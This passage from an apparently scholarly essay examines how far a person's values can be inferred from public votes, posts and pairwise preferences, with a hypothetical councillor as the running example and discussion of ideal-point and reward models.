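| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Shared reward model trained on each dataset | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Shared reward model plus persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Without a shared reward model, the best Chatbot Arena result was 4.4 points above that of the strongest rival prompt, a running list of facts about the user, but the examples account for all of the gain. Personas did better with a smaller model that had improved instructions for writing them, raising Chatbot Arena accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% without any examples. The shared reward model, which had learned what users in general like but had no information about who was asking, beat every version that relied on a description alone. Adding personas to it made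 a difference well within the margin of error.

PRISM participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI. Ryan and colleagues asked a language model whether each persona was a strong match for its user's statement. The largest model's personas matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for personas belonging to randomly chosen other users. The personas do contain something individual, but most of what makes them sound right, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers, applies to almost anyone.

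### Getting the reasons from the person

A system could ask for people's reasons instead of guessing them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people teach a program what they meant by "respectful" behavior. The participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid it shared with three other agents that had their own orchards. Each participant judged a few sample episodes and explained the judgments. A language model then suggested which features the participant seemed to be using, listed some others, and asked which of them mattered. Next, the participant judged the episode the model was least certain about. A model then used the whole conversation as its instructions for scoring new episodes.

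This "verbal reward model" reached 68% balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful episodes equally. A version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. The size of that gain is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 points.

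The apple study is good evidence for individual descriptions. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's judgments together scored 48%, no better than chance. In the car study, where people agreed more, a similar network trained on pooled judgments scored 77%, and separate networks trained on 30 judgments from each person averaged 79%. Both scored well above the dialogue, which used six examples per person. A description in words therefore seems most useful when people differ a lot and there is little data about each person.

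Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the model's suggestions, so the dialogue partly shaped the value it was meant to measure. That may be an improvement if people endorse the view they reach after thinking about it. But an assistant that suggested new considerations to Ruth before the referendum might change her vote as well as predict it.

A choice with a written explanation is closer to what a public record contains, since councillors often explain their votes. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them gave reasons.

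To estimate values from choices alone, Liscio and colleagues linked each option to the values that participants often mentioned in support of it, then added up the points a person gave to the options linked to each value. Suppose someone gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six and scores 100, while cooperation is linked to four of them and scores 80. If this person justifies the 30 points for "the market determines what is coming" by citing cooperation and doesn't mention cost, one of the researchers' methods removes the link between that option and cost-effectiveness for this person. Cost-effectiveness then falls to 70, and cooperation ranks first.

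Such corrections brought the estimates closer to the judgments of human evaluators. A strategy that prioritized correcting the labels of people whose choices and reasons conflicted most did not do substantially better than standard ways of choosing whom to ask.

The method relies on a claim by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If that is right, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of it. However, people sometimes choose by intuition and find reasons afterward. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they want to support deliberation, not model how individuals make moral decisions. Their test can't settle the matter either, because the evaluators were third parties and nobody asked the participants to rank their own values.

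### Which values a post expresses

In the energy study, a team of annotators had to agree on which values each explanation contained. Anyone who builds a profile from Ruth's posts faces the same task, and *Whose Values?* shows how much readers can differ. In that study, 1,079 Americans labeled 5,211 posts from X. They first completed a short training and passed a test on what the values meant. Each person then rated 30 posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition.

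One post was about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher after a professional team drafted him. One reader took it to be about gratitude toward people who help us, and so about caring and dependability, while another thought it was about the player's success. Across all posts, the average rank correlation between two readers of the same post was only 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the 19 values in the same order.

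| Compared with an individual reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| The trained model, personalized to the reader | 0.334 |

To personalize the predictions, the researchers asked each reader 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study. A second model combined those answers with the trained GPT-4o's ratings. Its predictions were closer to a reader's own ratings than either another person's or the other readers' average.

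These correlations make the disagreement look worse than it is. If two readers each find one value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent. The calculation also leaves out pairs who agree that a post expresses no values. Still, the average reader was 1.1 points from the other readers' consensus on the seven-point scale.

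Only some of this disagreement would average out over many posts. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value helped predict how strongly they saw it in other people's posts, which suggests that readers project their own values onto what they read. A system with a similar tendency would make the same error in all sixty of Ruth's posts, so reading more of them wouldn't help.

Personalization doesn't solve this problem, because it adapts the labels to the reader, not the writer. A system could learn to predict exactly what Ruth's neighbor sees in her posts without learning any more about what Ruth values. Having Ruth label her own posts would help, but then the assistant would rely on her answers as well as her public record.

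### Reading many statements together

Defenders of text-based profiles can reply that no one should infer a person's values from a single post. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that combines scores from many short statements. A language model breaks a text into statements that make sense on their own, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam." A second model estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and, if so, how likely it is to support or oppose that value. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, and a person's profile is their average score for each value.

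Ye and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs. Of 48,888 readings, 86.6% agreed with the blogger's overall profile, which they take as a sign that the method measures something stable. But bloggers of both sexes scored well above zero on nine of the ten values. The men's average for achievement was 0.76. If every reading were either full support or full opposition, this would mean 88% of the relevant statements supported achievement. Much of the agreement could therefore come from values that nearly all bloggers endorse, and those values would not help to tell one blogger from another.

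The results also barely correlate with those of an older method that counts value-related words, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.09 for the same broad value. Ye and colleagues reasonably attribute some of the mismatch to the older method, which counts the word "money" as a sign that the writer values power, even in a story about handing found money to the police. But none of their checks on the blogs compared the profiles with what the bloggers said they valued. They advise caution with subjective or controversial content. They also note that their blogs rarely dealt with controversial issues and that the people who checked the extracted statements had similar backgrounds. The method most needs further testing on controversial subjects such as a housing referendum.

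A better reply is that a profile doesn't have to name abstract values. It could record that Ruth voted for apartments beside the station, complained about rents and wanted a town veto over a state highway. Readers are more likely to agree on these facts than on how much "caring" they express, and Ruth could correct any that were wrong or out of date. Such a profile also keeps her combination of views, which an axis would lose. But the assistant would still have to weigh rents against the town's right to decide, and her record doesn't contain a choice between the two.

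## Third view: a public record shows the positions a person takes in public

Ruth Calder cast every council vote in front of her party and her voters, on motions someone else had proposed. This is a weakness for both a score on an axis and a description in words, because both rely on her acts as evidence of what she wants.

The public-positions view builds on Clinton's warning that a legislator's estimated ideal point may mix her own preferences with outside pressure. He adds that an ideal point could reflect either the policy she wants or only the position she wants to be seen taking.

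### Pressure shifts the estimate

Suppose Ruth's own ideal point is x, and her party's pressure makes her vote as if she stood a distance p further along the line. Clinton notes that an analyst will then recover

x* = x + p.

Suppose x is 0.2 and p is 0.8. On the station vote, with β = 1 and α = 0.5 as before, Ruth votes yes with probability Φ(0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5), or 69%. A colleague who has an ideal point of 1 and feels no pressure votes yes with the same probability, Φ(1 − 0.5). Their probabilities match on every motion, whatever its α and β, so we couldn't tell them apart even from a thousand votes. This is an example of a general limit on what we can infer from choices alone.

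In a secret-ballot referendum with the same α and β but no pressure, the colleague still votes yes with probability 69%, but Ruth's probability falls to Φ(−0.3), or 38%. An assistant that relied on her council votes would recommend that she vote yes, even though she leans toward no.

Pressure that pushed all nine councillors equally far would not affect comparisons between them, because votes determine only relative positions. But a party usually wants its members to vote alike. If the party line is at 1 and pressure moves each member halfway there, members at 0.2 and 0.8 vote as if they stood at 0.6 and 0.9. The gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, which makes the differences an assistant most needs harder to detect.

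Clinton expects pressure to vary between votes as well as between members, and some researchers use that variation to measure the pressure. One approach analyzes lopsided and close votes separately, assuming that a party has little reason to pressure members when the result is certain. If Ruth's lopsided votes put her at 0.2 and her close votes put her at 1, the difference is an estimate of p. However, lopsided votes usually reveal little about people near the middle, and a party may press for a show of unity even when it can't lose. Another approach uses whip counts, the tallies party leaders make of how members intend to vote. A member who told the leadership no and then voted yes probably yielded to pressure. Ruth's six contested votes are too few for the first method, and her record contains no equivalent of a whip count for the second.

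Researchers have obtained data on votes in Switzerland's lower house that the public could not see, which provide more direct evidence that visibility changes votes. Hug and Wüest (2014) found in *Party pressure in roll call votes* that members took more leftist positions when their votes were open to scrutiny. In *Selection effects in roll call votes*, Hug examined all the chamber's votes from 1995 to 2003 and found that parties were more united, on average, in the published votes. The usual figures on party discipline were therefore biased, because they used only those votes.

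### Who decides what comes to a vote

Ruth could vote as she pleased and her record could still be misleading, because she doesn't control the council's agenda. Clinton studied this problem with simulations because they let the analyst compare the estimates with the true ideal points.

He placed 51 imaginary legislators between −1 and 1, with 22 on the left and 29 on the right, and spread 1,000 existing policies evenly over the same range. In one version, a member of the majority, the agenda setter, decides which policies the chamber may reconsider. If the agenda setter allows a vote, the chamber replaces the policy with the median legislator's ideal point. The agenda setter therefore blocks the vote whenever he prefers the existing policy to that point.

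Suppose the median legislator is at 0 and the agenda setter is at 0.5. An existing policy at 0.8 is 0.3 away from the setter. A vote would move it to 0, which is 0.5 away from him, so he blocks the vote. Its cutpoint would have been 0.4, halfway between 0 and 0.8. He blocks every vote on a policy between 0 and 1, so all the missing cutpoints lie between 0 and 0.5. None of the remaining votes divides the legislators in that range, so they vote alike apart from random errors, and the method places them close together.

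Clinton compared these estimates with ones from 1,000 votes whose cutpoints he had spread evenly. He also tried two other sets of agenda rules and three levels of random voting error, and ran each combination 50 times. Every set of estimates correlated with the true ideal points at 0.96 or better. But at the middle level of error, the estimated distance between the median legislator and the agenda setter was 0.64 with evenly spread cutpoints and only 0.37 when the agenda setter could block votes, even though the legislators were the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee correct distances, which an assistant needs to calculate how likely Ruth is to vote yes.

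The bunching was worst when legislators made almost no errors, and it faded when they made many. Someone who occasionally votes against her own position does so more often when a cutpoint is nearby, so her errors help locate her even if no cutpoint falls between her and her neighbors. Ruth would therefore be hardest to place if she voted very predictably on an agenda that somebody else controlled.

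Evidence from the European Parliament is more reassuring. Hix, Noury and Roland (2018), in *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, cite an earlier count showing that recorded votes were far from a random sample in 1999 and 2000, when four committees accounted for over two-thirds of recorded votes but less than a third of all votes. At the time, the parliament recorded how members voted only if a political group or enough individual members requested it. In 2009 it began recording every final vote on legislation. If groups had been requesting records mainly when they expected to look united, this change should have lowered their measured unity on final votes relative to other votes.

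That didn't happen to any detectable degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, average unity rose from 0.782 to 0.793 on final votes and from 0.760 to 0.788 on amendments, and the difference between those changes was not statistically significant. Hix and colleagues conclude that the bias from strategic requests is negligible at best. But they measured the unity of groups, not the positions of individuals. They also say their design can't show how members would have voted without a record, which is what the Swiss studies examine. Any comparison of votes also leaves out motions that never reached the floor.

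Absences can create the same problem as a controlled agenda. In Clinton's extreme example, a legislator who turns up only for party-line votes looks like an extremist, because she always votes with the most extreme members of her party. Absences are rare in the US Congress, so they matter for only a few members. They matter more where people stay away to avoid taking a position.

### Posts and silence

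People can choose which issues they post about. Suppose Ruth agrees with her party on six of ten issues and posts only about those six. Every post supports the party, so a system that treated the other four issues as random gaps would estimate her agreement at 100% instead of 60%. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because she would keep avoiding those same four issues. The economists Morales and Samahita distinguish this silence from publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private opinion. A careful system could at least notice that Ruth never posts about some issues.

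People do misstate their views in public. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran experiments with college students and found that concern for their social image made the attitudes they reported in public differ from those they reported in private. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University, puts the loss of information at 30% to 50%. In the spatial model, such social pressure can both shift a speaker's apparent position and lower the statement's discrimination parameter. If nearly everyone says the same thing in public, saying it reveals little about anyone. The students were answering questions on sensitive subjects, so the loss is probably smaller for a post about a library opening, but such a post reveals little about Ruth's values anyway.

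Politicians also post different things on different platforms. In *Adapting Public Personas*, Qi, Dave and Ling (2025) collected material from 540 members of Congress for the five months around the 2024 election. They used language models to label each text's topic and score its stance from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). Election messages were most common on TikTok, where users are younger, while Facebook and X had more posts about constituent services. Republicans expressed stronger views than Democrats on Facebook and X, while Democrats expressed stronger views on TikTok and their official websites.

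Qi and colleagues interpret this as legislators tailoring their public image to each audience, but they did not test what caused the patterns. Only 77 of the members had TikTok accounts, and 64 of those were Democrats, so some of the differences between platforms may come from differences in who used them. The stance scores were also rough, matching human labels between 53% and 74% of the time. The topic differences are still a reason for concern about profiles built from a single platform, since a profile based only on Ruth's event announcements would contain little about her views on housing.

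### When sources disagree about the same person

If each source has its own distortion, comparing several of them might reveal what they have in common. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, treat a politician's estimated position from source s as

estimate from source s = shared position + part specific to source s.

Roll calls differ from the platforms that candidates publish on their campaign websites. Legislators vote on what reaches the floor, in a setting that most of the public finds hard to follow. Candidates writing a platform can raise almost any issue and are trying to win votes. Campaign donations differ from both because donors, rather than the candidate, decide whether to give.

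As with the positions Barberá estimated from Twitter follows, the three sources agree well when both parties are combined but much less within each party. Among Democrats, positions based on donations correlate at only 0.017 with positions based on votes, and slightly negatively with positions based on platforms. The table shows four candidates' percentile ranks within their own parties, with higher numbers meaning more conservative.

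| Candidate | Votes | Donations | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsi Gabbard, Democrat, 2018 | 79 | 63 | 98 |
| Jim Cooper, Democrat, 2018 | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| Laurel Lee, Republican, 2022 | 25 | 32 | 97 |
| Victoria Spartz, Republican, 2022 | 44 | 89 | 67 |

Cooper was among the most conservative Democrats by every measure. Lee was fairly moderate for a Republican in her votes and donations, but the platform on her website was one of the most conservative in the party. A profile of Lee based on her website would therefore be very different from one based on her votes.

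The choice of source can reverse a finding. Meisels and colleagues compared Democratic members whose positions they could measure by donations, votes and platforms. Members who were more liberal by the donation measure had more donors, but those who were more liberal by the vote measure had fewer. They found no clear relationship between platform positions and the number of donors.

Their remedy is consensus multidimensional scaling, which first calculates the distance between every pair of politicians in each source. After rescaling each source, it searches for a single set of positions whose distances best match those from all the sources together. Suppose Ruth's colleagues Ann and Ben are at 0 and 2 in both sources, while Ruth is at 1 in her votes and 1.6 in her posts. The method puts her at about 1.3. The part of each source that the consensus doesn't account for is specific to that source.

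Because the method uses distances, each source's zero point and units don't matter. The method also skips any pair of people for whom a source has no data, so Meisels and colleagues could include every House candidate from 2016 to 2024 who appeared in at least two of the sources, for 5,389 combinations of candidate and election year. Missing data can still change the results, though. When the researchers withheld Gabbard's platform, her consensus position became more liberal because the remaining sources were less conservative. Ruth's consensus position would similarly depend on which parts of her record survived.

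More basically, the method finds what the sources share, which may not be what the person wants. If Ruth's party shifts both her votes and her posts by 0.8, those sources agree on x + p, and the consensus estimate still includes the pressure. Adding donations wouldn't help if she also gives to please her party. Meisels and colleagues acknowledge this by remaining neutral on whether the shared position reflects deeply held beliefs, strategy or party loyalty. Combining sources therefore protects against the quirks of any one of them, but to remove pressure, an analyst would need at least one source that the pressure doesn't affect.

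### Values that change with the audience

People adjust to their audience in private messages too. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, asked 18 people to upload 79 chat histories, each with a particular person or group. A language model rated every conversation on ten basic values, such as achievement, power and benevolence, and the system averaged the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

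To test whether the profiles differed, Koo and colleagues held out some conversations and had a program predict, from the value ratings alone, which relationship each came from. The program was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. So the values people express vary with their audience, but usually not enough to identify the relationship from a single conversation.

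Before seeing any results, the participants also answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of some value toward one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2% of their answers agreed with the system about the direction of the difference. The system is probably less accurate on subtler differences, since the questions covered the largest ones it had found.

One participant had led one group project and been a member of another. His messages expressed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, which he attributed to his role. Another scored high on achievement in a group for finishing video games as fast as possible, mostly because that was what the group talked about. Some of the variation therefore comes from the choice of topic, as it does with public posts. A third participant said that achievement mattered far more to them than their chats suggested.

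Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as the authentic one. That is reasonable for a tool meant to help people reflect on themselves, but an assistant advising Ruth on a secret ballot has to decide which profile to use. The study is also small, and most of its participants were young and university-educated. Still, if people show different values to a friend and a boss, a record that shows Ruth mainly as a councillor addressing her town probably leaves out much of what she values.

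### When the public position is the right target

Clinton writes that scholars face almost no barriers when they use roll calls to describe legislators' public positions. Research on how well politicians represent their constituents often requires only those positions.

The same is true of many questions people might ask an AI about Ruth. A residents' group that wants to know how she will vote on the next apartment proposal needs x + p, because her party will be watching that vote too. In the earlier example, the right forecast is 69%, but an analyst who used only her private ideal point would forecast 38%. An assistant drafting a speech for her should probably also start from her public positions, since her audience will hold her to them.

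Even then, the forecast works only while the pressure stays the same. If Ruth left her party or announced her retirement, p could change quickly while x stayed the same, and her past votes would then predict her next vote less accurately.

Pressure and values also overlap more than x + p implies. Ruth might believe that a councillor elected on a party ticket owes the party her support, or that she should vote as her constituents wish even when she disagrees. In that case p reflects something she values, and an assistant would be wrong to subtract it to find the "real" Ruth. But these beliefs are about how to act as a representative. In the referendum she represents only herself, so these beliefs may give her no reason to follow her party.

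## What choices alone can and cannot determine

Party pressure that makes Ruth Calder vote exactly like a colleague who feels none is one example of a failure of identification. Some of these failures are harmless and only mean that two analysts express the same predictions in different numbers. Others would change what the assistant should tell Ruth.

### Relabeling the scale

In the spatial model, Ruth votes yes with probability Φ(βx − α). An analyst can move and stretch the scale by replacing every ideal point x with x* = cx + b, then cancel the effect by adjusting each vote's parameters:

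β* = β/c and α* = α + βb/c, so that β*x* − α* = βx − α.

On the station vote, an ideal point of 1 with β = 1 and α = 0.5 gives a 69% chance of a yes. Multiplying the ideal point by c = 10 and adding b = 50 makes it 60, while β becomes 0.1 and α becomes 5.5. The chance is still Φ(6 − 5.5), or 69%. A negative c also leaves the chance unchanged, but it swaps left and right. Clinton and colleagues compare the problem to forecasting tomorrow's temperature without first choosing Fahrenheit or Celsius.

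When there are two axes, the analyst can also rotate them without changing the predictions. Suppose the first axis measures support for building, the second measures support for local control, and Ruth is at (1, 1). A motion with discrimination parameters of 1 and −0.5 gives her a total of 0.5 before subtracting α. After a 45-degree rotation, Ruth is at (1.41, 0), the motion's parameters are 0.35 and −1.06, and the total is still 0.5. An analyst using the original axes would report that Ruth has firm views on two subjects, while one using the rotated axes would report a very firm view on one subject and none on the other. A reader would get quite different impressions of her from the two profiles.

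Clinton and colleagues report Rivers's result that removing these ambiguities with d axes takes d(d + 1) independent restrictions on the ideal points. The origin can move along each axis, which accounts for d of them. Describing how the axes are stretched, turned and slanted takes a d-by-d table of numbers, which accounts for the other d². One axis therefore needs two restrictions, and two axes need six.

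Fixing the positions of d + 1 people supplies the required d(d + 1) constraints, since each position has d coordinates. For the US Senate on one axis, an analyst could put Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. Two axes require three people who don't all lie on one line. The common convention of a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is slightly weaker, because it doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive. *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation* (Jackman 2001) counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions under a similar convention, since an analyst can reverse either or both axes and can also swap them. Rotating the axes by any other angle would also preserve the predictions, unless a further assumption fixes the angle.

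This arithmetic doesn't determine what an axis is called, so analysts choose a name by looking at which votes discriminate most strongly along it. If the station vote and the tax-cut vote both do, "pro-building" and "pro-spending" fit the council's axis equally well, and an assistant that took either label literally could answer a question about the other incorrectly. Jackman prefers to fix the meaning in advance with reference proposals. For example, the analyst might specify that the parking-garage vote separates people on the first axis and not at all on the second. He finds this easier than choosing reference legislators, because with several axes it is often unclear who belongs at the extremes.

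### Putting two people on one scale

Any shift or stretch of the scale applies to all nine members of Ruth's council. If Ruth is twice as far from Ben as from Ann on a single axis, that remains true however the analyst relabels the axis. But the next town's council has a scale with its own zero point and unit, so a member there who scores 0.5 may be far keener on building than a member of Ruth's council who scores 0.5.

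Linking the two scales requires people or motions common to both councils. Two people who had served on both would be enough, provided their views hadn't changed. One motion that divided both councils would also be enough, because its α and β on each scale give two equations for the unknown b and c. But the motion has to mean the same thing in both places. Councillors might vote for apartments near the station to lower rents in one town and to do a landowner a favor in the other.

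Surveys have a similar problem, because respondents use numbered scales differently. *Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2022) describes a method that uses people's placements of the same political parties to put parties and voters on one scale. Suppose Ruth places her own party at 4, its rival at 8 and herself at 5, while her neighbor places the same parties at 2 and 8 and himself at 5. If we set Ruth's party at 0 and its rival at 1, Ruth is at 0.25 and her neighbor is at 0.5, although both placed themselves at 5. The correction works only if they agree about where the parties stand and use the scale differently, not if they really disagree about what the parties stand for.

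An assistant that serves only Ruth still depends on such links, because it uses α and β from other people and so has to assume that Ruth saw the same choice they did.

### Any ideal points can fit any votes

A well-anchored scale can still give wrong positions if people's preferences don't have the shape the model assumes. The standard models assume symmetry, so that Ruth dislikes an option two units to her left exactly as much as one two units to her right. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, studies what can be inferred from votes without assuming symmetry. He requires only that each person's utility be strictly concave, so that it has a single peak and falls more and more steeply on either side.

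Suppose Ruth and Ann both have an ideal point of 0, and the council must choose between −1 and +1. Ruth's utility is −2x² to the left of 0 and −x² to the right, so she would lose 2 from −1 and 1 from +1, and she votes for +1. Ann's utility is the mirror image, and she votes for −1. They want the same policy but disagree about which departure from it is worse. Ruth would be indifferent between −1 and about +1.41, so an analyst who assumed that utility was symmetric would estimate her ideal point as the midpoint, 0.21, and Ann's as −0.21.

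Kalandrakis proves that if nobody knows where the options are, any set of ideal points can fit any voting record perfectly, even on one axis and without random errors. One set of option locations works for all the voters at once.

A simple version of his construction places each vote's options inside those of the vote before. The nine councillors' ideal points can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The first contested vote is between −7 and 7, the second between −6 and 6, and so on down to −2 and 2. Each vote then has one option on each side of every councillor's ideal point, and her utility can fall faster on the side she rejected. For example, a councillor who chose 2 over −2 and −3 over 3 could lose 1 unit of utility at 2, 1.5 at −2, 3 at −3 and 4 at 3. Those losses agree with both votes and grow at an increasing rate on each side, whether her ideal point is −0.9, 0 or 0.9. To fit the next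 vote outward, her utility only has to drop more on the side she rejected.

These options may seem contrived because they all lie outside the range of what the councillors want, but Kalandrakis points out that their locations can usually shift a little and still fit the votes. When the councillors' ideal points differ, he can also keep at least one option in each vote between the outermost ones.

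Kalandrakis illustrates the theorem with six senators and 675 votes from the 108th US Congress. NOMINATE places the senators in a familiar left-to-right order. Kalandrakis instead puts the most liberal and the most conservative of the six together at the far left, and the two most moderate at the far right. His theorem implies that this arrangement can also reproduce every vote they cast, with some set of option locations and concave utilities.

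Knowing which options recur across votes can help, even if we don't know their positions. Suppose the council compares apartments with a car park, and then offices with apartments. Ruth's votes put the car park last, Ann's put the offices last, and Ben's put the apartments last. On a single line, one of the three options must be in the middle, and nobody with a single-peaked utility ranks the middle option last, so we can reject the one-axis model. But Kalandrakis (2010) proves in *Rationalizable voting* that with two or more axes, knowing which options recur places no restriction on ideal points. On a plane, the options can be arranged like points on a circle, with none of them in the middle.

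### What known locations add

When the options have known locations, a person's votes limit where her ideal point can be. On one axis, Kalandrakis's condition requires that no option she rejected lie between her ideal point and the option she chose over it. It also requires that, for any two of her votes, the two rejected options not both lie between the two chosen ones.

The minimum wage is one of his examples of an issue with a natural scale. Suppose Ruth votes for $15 over $12, and for $18 over $20. If her utility is single-peaked, her ideal wage is between $12 and $20. If she had instead chosen $12 over $15 and $20 over $18, no single-peaked utility could explain her votes, because she would have to dislike the middle of the range more than either end.

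If we also assumed symmetry, we could narrow Ruth's ideal wage to between $13.50 and $19. Without that assumption, we can still use the wider range to predict that she should prefer $12 to $10, and $20 to $25. We can't predict whether she would choose $14 or $16.

When policies vary along more than one axis, a person's votes fit a concave utility function only if every group of them meets a condition: at least one option she rejected lies outside the region enclosed by her ideal point and the options she chose. Otherwise, the rejected option she liked least would be surrounded by options she liked more, which concave utility rules out. Kalandrakis shows that a computer can check this condition quickly even for a long record. His tests assume that every vote is sincere and free of error, so an actual record, which includes mistakes and bargains, would need a looser version.

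The options' locations have to come from a source other than the votes. Kalandrakis suggests analyzing the texts of bills or surveying experts, who need to establish only the order of the options if there is one axis. Ruth's votes on the library budget and the property tax probably involved amounts, which provide a natural scale. The station vote has no such scale, and it matters more for the referendum.

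### How much rests on symmetry

A defender of the usual estimates could reasonably reply that symmetry is a natural starting point if we know nothing about how a person's losses differ on the two sides, and that the resulting estimates look right. NOMINATE, for example, puts liberals on the left and conservatives on the right, as anyone who follows Congress would.

Kalandrakis answers that even if the scores match our prior beliefs, that can't show that the votes taught us anything. If another arrangement of senators fits the same votes, the assumption ruled it out, not the votes. He accepts that the scores summarize voting patterns. We can say that Senator Sarbanes voted more like Senator Schumer than like Senator Nelson of Florida, but not that he did so because he was more liberal than Nelson.

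This is logically correct, but evidence from outside the votes deserves more weight. Barberá's estimates of legislators' positions, based on who follows them on Twitter, agree closely with estimates based on their votes. If the true order of legislators were as strange as Kalandrakis's rearrangement, it would be hard to explain why their followers sort themselves in the familiar order. But the follower model also assumes symmetry, and the agreement is much weaker within each party. So this evidence supports the broad division between parties much better than it supports a small difference like the one between Ruth and Ann.

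Asymmetries are a problem when they differ between people, because no single relabeling of the axis can remove both Ruth's and Ann's. If everybody judged wages by percentage change instead of dollars, their utilities would be lopsided in dollars, but an analyst could make them all symmetric by relabeling the axis.

A symmetric model may still predict well as long as new choices resemble old ones. With Ruth's position estimated at 0.21, the model correctly predicts that she prefers +1 to −1. But if the choice is between 0 and 0.3, it gives her a better than even chance of choosing 0.3, because 0.21 is closer to 0.3 than to 0. She would actually choose 0, which is her true ideal point. A referendum with an unusual pair of options could expose this kind of error after years of accurate predictions.

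Some conclusions need weaker assumptions. *Nonparametric Ideal-Point Estimation and Inference* (Tahk, 2018) shows that minimal assumptions support some inferences about the relative positions of two pairs of legislators, and combines these inferences into estimates for all legislators. *One-Dimensional Scaling without Apologies* (Kalandrakis, 2022) derives a "balance condition" under which an analyst can recover the order of political parties on one axis without assuming a particular formula. The assistant could use an order to determine whether Ruth favors building more than Ann does, but not how likely Ruth is to vote yes.

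### When the options are texts

Reward models avoid the problem of unknown locations. Developers have the text of both answers, so they know both embeddings. If a person's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B))),

where φ(A) is the embedding of answer A and w is the person's list of weights. Only w is unknown.

Knowing the options' locations helps less here than it does with the minimum wage. Kalandrakis's condition can rule something out only when rejected options lie among chosen ones. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, and in that many, a few hundred texts will almost never surround one another, so nearly any consistent set of choices would satisfy the condition for nearly any ideal point. The estimate therefore depends on assuming the weighted-sum formula, just as estimates in the spatial model depend on assuming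 symmetry.

Even if the formula is right, one person's choices don't determine most of the weights. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, ten comparisons leave at least 4,086 independent directions in which w could change without affecting the fit. This is a good reason to estimate only a few weights per user, on scoring functions shared across users.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate such weights from pairwise choices and report a plausible range for each. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These rates are close to the intended 90%, but the intervals could still be wide. The simulated users also followed the model's assumptions, so the test couldn't show what happens when a user cares about something that none of the shared functions measures.

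The same problem can arise with the embedding. If two answers differ in a way that matters to Ruth but have nearly the same embedding, no set of weights can separate them. If the missing feature usually accompanies another one, the model will attribute her preference to that other feature. Suppose Ruth prefers answers that cite the town's figures, and these tend to be longer. If the embedding captures length but not the source of the figures, the model will learn to predict that she prefers long answers. It will predict well as long as the longer answers are the ones with the town's figures, but it will overestimate how much she likes a long answer with national figures.

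Public acts make this worse because people vote on a motion's consequences, while an embedding represents its wording. Ruth may have voted against selling part of the park because of who the buyer was, and the motion might not have named the buyer.

### What pairwise comparisons recover

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask when the Bradley-Terry model can represent the probabilities in the data that one answer beats another for a given prompt. The model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores must determine how often people choose one answer over the other. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so they must choose A over C 88% of the time. They prove that the probabilities meet this requirement if, for each prompt, the process that produces the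 preferred answer is independent of the one that produces the rejected answer.

If no set of scores can reproduce people's choice probabilities, training converges on the Bradley-Terry model that comes closest to them, averaged over the pairs that people compared. A different selection of pairs could therefore produce different scores from the same people. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumptions held and 6.6 points when they didn't. More data reduced both errors, but no amount would eliminate the second.

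People compare answers to the same prompt, and only score differences matter, so a fully flexible model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. A score of 1.2 for an answer about housing would then not be comparable with a score of 0.8 for an answer about buses, even for the same user.

The training comparisons may also fail to cover the differences that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. If connectivity is zero, two reward models could agree on every training comparison and still disagree about new ones. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

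| Training data | Size of score gaps | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
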